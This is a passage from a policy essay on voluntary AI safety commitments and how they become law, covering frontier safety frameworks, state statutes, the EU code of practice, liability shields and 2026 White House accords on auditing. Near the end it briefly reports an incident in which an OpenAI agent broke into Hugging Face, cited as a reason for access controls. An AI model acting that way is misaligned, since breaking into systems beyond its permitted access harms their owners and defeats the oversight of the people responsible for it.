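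The firmest finding is that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress, so even researchers who went through hundreds of documents could not establish who had complied. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to each company's role, and a public report from every signatory after, say, six months. That would also help show what companies had changed because of the pledge.

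### Frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that was easier to check. They agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their most capable models and handling severe risks, by the next summit in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of them had published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

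Newer figures do not show much growth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, also count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. Later counts will be a weaker measure of voluntary compliance, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that 17 companies in China signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 and that five others signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities such as self-replication but has not published the results.

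A company can technically keep the Seoul promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores rate what companies wrote, so a firm could do better or worse in practice. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, and it comes from earlier work led by one of the paper's authors. Comparing the companies with each other avoids some of this difficulty. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already made each of these stronger commitments, so the others cannot easily call them impossible.

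The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most described no executive responsible for risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

Critics of soft law complain about vague wording, and most companies use it even for serious steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says it "may consider" pausing can keep going despite every warning sign without breaking its word, which would leave the FTC with no broken promise to take to court.

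## How voluntary rules become binding law

A company can word its own framework so loosely that the company never breaks it, but legislators can give a voluntary rule legal force, a process known as hardening. Marchant described this process in his 2019 essay and suggested that soft law can be a transitional phase in which people learn what works before the government regulates.

His example of hardening in AI was weak. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar principles. The resolution recorded lawmakers' opinion but imposed no duties, so companies could still ignore the principles. In a better example from the essay, a House of Lords committee recommended an ethical code for AI in Britain's public and private sectors, and said the code could become the basis for a statute if one was needed.

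### Marchant's forecast

Marchant also predicted no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time", barring a disaster, which he thought would provoke a drastic and poorly matched response. Without one, he expected piecemeal rules.

The European Union regulated AI without a disaster to prompt it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a little over two years after the essay, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Five and a half years may count as "some time", but the phrase is too vague to tell. Marchant made the forecast because he thought AI was too varied and fast-moving for comprehensive rules to be feasible in the short term, yet the EU managed to write one statute that covers hiring software, medical devices and chatbots.

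The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The Commission's power to fine those developers began a year later. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were not ready. This supports Hadfield and Clark's view that legislators can require safety before anyone has agreed how to test for it.

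In the United States the forecast has held for almost eight years. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, published by the privacy association IAPP, that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, which is the pacing problem. He also called consensus "elusive", which is politics. Politics probably explains more of the federal delay, because state legislators faced the same technology and still passed laws, though narrower ones than the AI Act.

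### Rewarding companies that follow a standard

Texas encourages companies to follow a voluntary standard without requiring it. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing a system meant to encourage self-harm. If the state attorney general sues a company, the company can raise an affirmative defence, which lets it avoid liability by proving certain facts even if the accusation is true. Fryc describes the defence as an incentive to comply with the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognized framework.

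The defence is narrow. The company must have discovered the violation itself, for example through an internal review while substantially complying with the framework. The defence also applies only to cases brought by the attorney general, so it does not stop an injured user from suing for negligence. Because the Act's main prohibitions for private companies require intent, a developer that was only careless has little need of the defence. Texas has given the NIST framework some legal weight, but probably not enough to change the behaviour of many companies.

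Colorado went further in 2024. Its original AI Act required companies using high-risk systems to adopt a risk-management program in line with the NIST framework, the international standard ISO 42001, or an equivalent. Companies that did so also gained a defence against enforcement by the attorney general. A state working group later proposed a revision that removed the references to outside standards. Montana's narrower law requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk-management framework that takes outside standards into account.

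The same NIST document therefore has a different legal effect in each state. Following it is a partial defence in Texas, while in Montana a company only has to consider it, and only for some uses.

### Making companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 gives legal force to the frontier safety frameworks that companies had been publishing voluntarily. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Before the law, a developer that departed from its framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a deception claim.

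The company in the earlier example promised outside testing and then released its model after a week of internal tests. If the promise is in its framework, California can penalise the company without showing that the model hurt anyone or that customers relied on the promise. But the law enforces only what the company wrote, so if the company promised outside testing only "where appropriate", the state faces much the same difficulty as the FTC would.

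SB 53 does, however, list subjects that every framework must address, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. Several companies left these out when frameworks were voluntary. A company must also disclose whether and how far it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, as Fryc explains. This doesn't require the company to meet any of them. The law makes it easier to compare developers and harder for them to abandon a commitment quietly, but does much less to strengthen weak commitments.

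New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits are a response to the main weakness of the 2023 White House commitments, which was that outsiders had to judge companies by what the companies chose to publish. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a test took place. How useful the audits are will depend on how much access auditors get and how independent they are of the companies that pay them.

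### Using a code to prove compliance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works differently from the Texan and Californian laws. The binding duty is in the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but leaves much of the method open, and the code supplies that method. Developers that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

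Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but they gave up an agreed way of showing that they do. That matters because the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This arrangement addresses Marchant's worry that careful firms join voluntary programs and careless ones stay out, because in the EU a company that stays out of the program still has the legal duty. It also lets a developer use a better method than the code's. But the EU had to pass a statute first, which soft law was supposed to make less urgent.

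### Marchant's liability shield

Marchant now wants states to pass statutes too. In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Buckwald propose that states protect AI systems from liability if the systems conform to recognized, comprehensive risk-management standards. Legislatures would not have to write the technical rules, and companies could still ignore the standards if they accepted the ordinary risk of being sued.

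Suppose the company in the testing example had followed a recognized standard and was then sued for negligence. Under existing law, following the standard would help its defence but would not settle the case. Under a full shield, the injured user would lose if the company proved that it had followed the standard. A state could also choose a weaker version, in which courts presume that a conforming company was careful unless the user proves otherwise.

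Fryc reports that bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product-liability suits if they test and audit their systems in line with industry best practice. To qualify, developers would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies that only use someone else's system would face a lighter requirement, a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

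The proposal changes Marchant's earlier position in two ways. In 2019 he suggested that courts could treat a company's failure to follow a private standard as evidence of carelessness. The shield adds a reward for following one, which a legislature would have to provide. His explanation of what stands in the way of regulation is also more political. In 2019 he mostly blamed features of AI itself, such as its breadth and speed. Marchant and Buckwald start from the fact that the federal government is not regulating AI and is threatening to preempt (override) the laws of states that do and to restrict their funding. They also fear that conflicting state requirements will hold back innovation and harm national security. The shield is meant to let states act without adding to that conflict.

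Marchant and Buckwald discuss drawbacks to the model but conclude that liability shields are a simple and positive step. The most obvious drawback is that injured people could go without compensation because the company had followed the right procedures. This would be easier to accept if conforming systems were reliably safe, but risk-management standards mostly describe a process. Under the NIST framework, an organisation identifies, measures and manages its risks, and decides for itself how much risk is too much. A company could document a danger, accept it, release the product and still conform.

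Someone also has to decide which standards qualify and whether a company has met them. Most of the bills Fryc surveyed do not specify who decides which standards qualify. One New York bill would let the attorney general designate them, which would at least stop companies from choosing the easiest ones.

A rebuttable presumption looks better than a full shield from liability. It would still reward companies that follow a standard, but an injured person could win by showing that the company knew about a serious remaining danger. Courts already make a similar exception when they set punitive damages. A full shield would give companies more certainty, but it would require a much better standard than a general guide to managing risk.

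### Who writes the standards

Once a statute rewards companies for meeting a private standard, the people who write the standard help decide who wins in court. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the fullest case for trusting private bodies to write these standards. They mean voluntary standards that companies, academics and campaigners negotiate in open organisations, not broad ethical principles, which they think do too little to guide developers.

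In Mueller and Yoo's view, ideal rules for AI would be democratically accountable, expert, precise, quick to change and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Accountability takes time, for example, and precise rules go out of date sooner. They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana" fallacy of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They argue that private standards draw on more expertise than regulation as it actually exists, adapt faster, cross borders more easily and allow rival approaches to compete.

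Supporters of this approach call it "second-best", as Marchant did in 2019, and concede that standards are not binding, may lack democratic legitimacy and are open to capture by industry. They think careful design and government support can keep these problems manageable.

Hadfield and Clark's complaint about a democratic deficit applies here, because many of the decisions are not technical. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, but it is a question of fairness how many such errors are acceptable and whether the rate must be the same for men and women. Engineers have no special authority to decide this, and companies that sell the tool have an interest in the answer.

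When a legislature gives a standard legal force, it addresses the problem that standards are not binding but makes the lack of democratic control over them more serious. A bad voluntary standard can do only limited damage, because courts are free to disregard it. If the law shields those who follow the standard from liability, however, the same standard could prevent an injured person from recovering anything.

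Letting anybody take part is only a partial answer to this objection. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership and does most of its work on open mailing lists. But a large developer can pay several employees to attend meetings for years, which few consumer groups can afford. Mueller and Yoo recognise that barriers to participation are a problem. Government funding for outside participants would reduce them.

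A stronger reply is to give a public authority the final decision. The EU did this with its code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, about a thousand people and organisations could comment, and EU authorities had to find it adequate before developers could rely on it. For high-risk systems, the Commission can write its own specifications if the private standards bodies fail to produce suitable standards. Industry still influences the result, but it cannot turn its preferred text into law by itself.

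Hadfield and Clark propose their own remedy, regulatory markets, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. This would return the value judgements to elected officials. It would also tempt regulators to attract customers by being lenient, so the government would need enough expertise to notice and the will to withdraw licences.

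Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, and leave out combinations of the two for lack of space. Yet Texas, California and the EU have chosen such combinations. The case for letting private bodies write the technical detail is good, but it does not show that those bodies should also decide how much risk the public must accept.

### From binding rules back to pledges

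Governments can also move from binding rules to voluntary ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a voluntary review of new AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

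The White House reviewed the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in August but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). There are good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret. It is harder to justify hiding what the companies agreed to do, because this rules out most indirect enforcement, since insurers and customers cannot hold a company to terms they have never seen.

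The next set of pledges was public. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies undertook to:

- put strong internal controls on their models;
- have an internal team monitor them;
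- bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- set up a board committee to consider the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond. He did not mention the FTC, which has the clearest power to act when a company breaks a public promise.

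The accord allows for its commitments to become law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions about frontier AI open (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

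The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Step for each company | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team to watch over model safety | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Make public a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
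| Bring its own minimum standards for these controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are a response to incidents including one in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

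These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments. In January anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that falsely answers yes could face a deception claim. But the companies choose their own minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board.

The accord should put auditors inside six companies at least a year before Illinois's audit requirement starts, so the voluntary route is faster, as Marchant would expect. The Illinois audits will happen every year, whether or not a company still wants them. The two could work well together if legislators learn from the early audits what to require. But some in Congress have already tried to preempt state AI laws, and if they succeed without passing a federal audit requirement, the voluntary audits may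 be the only ones left.
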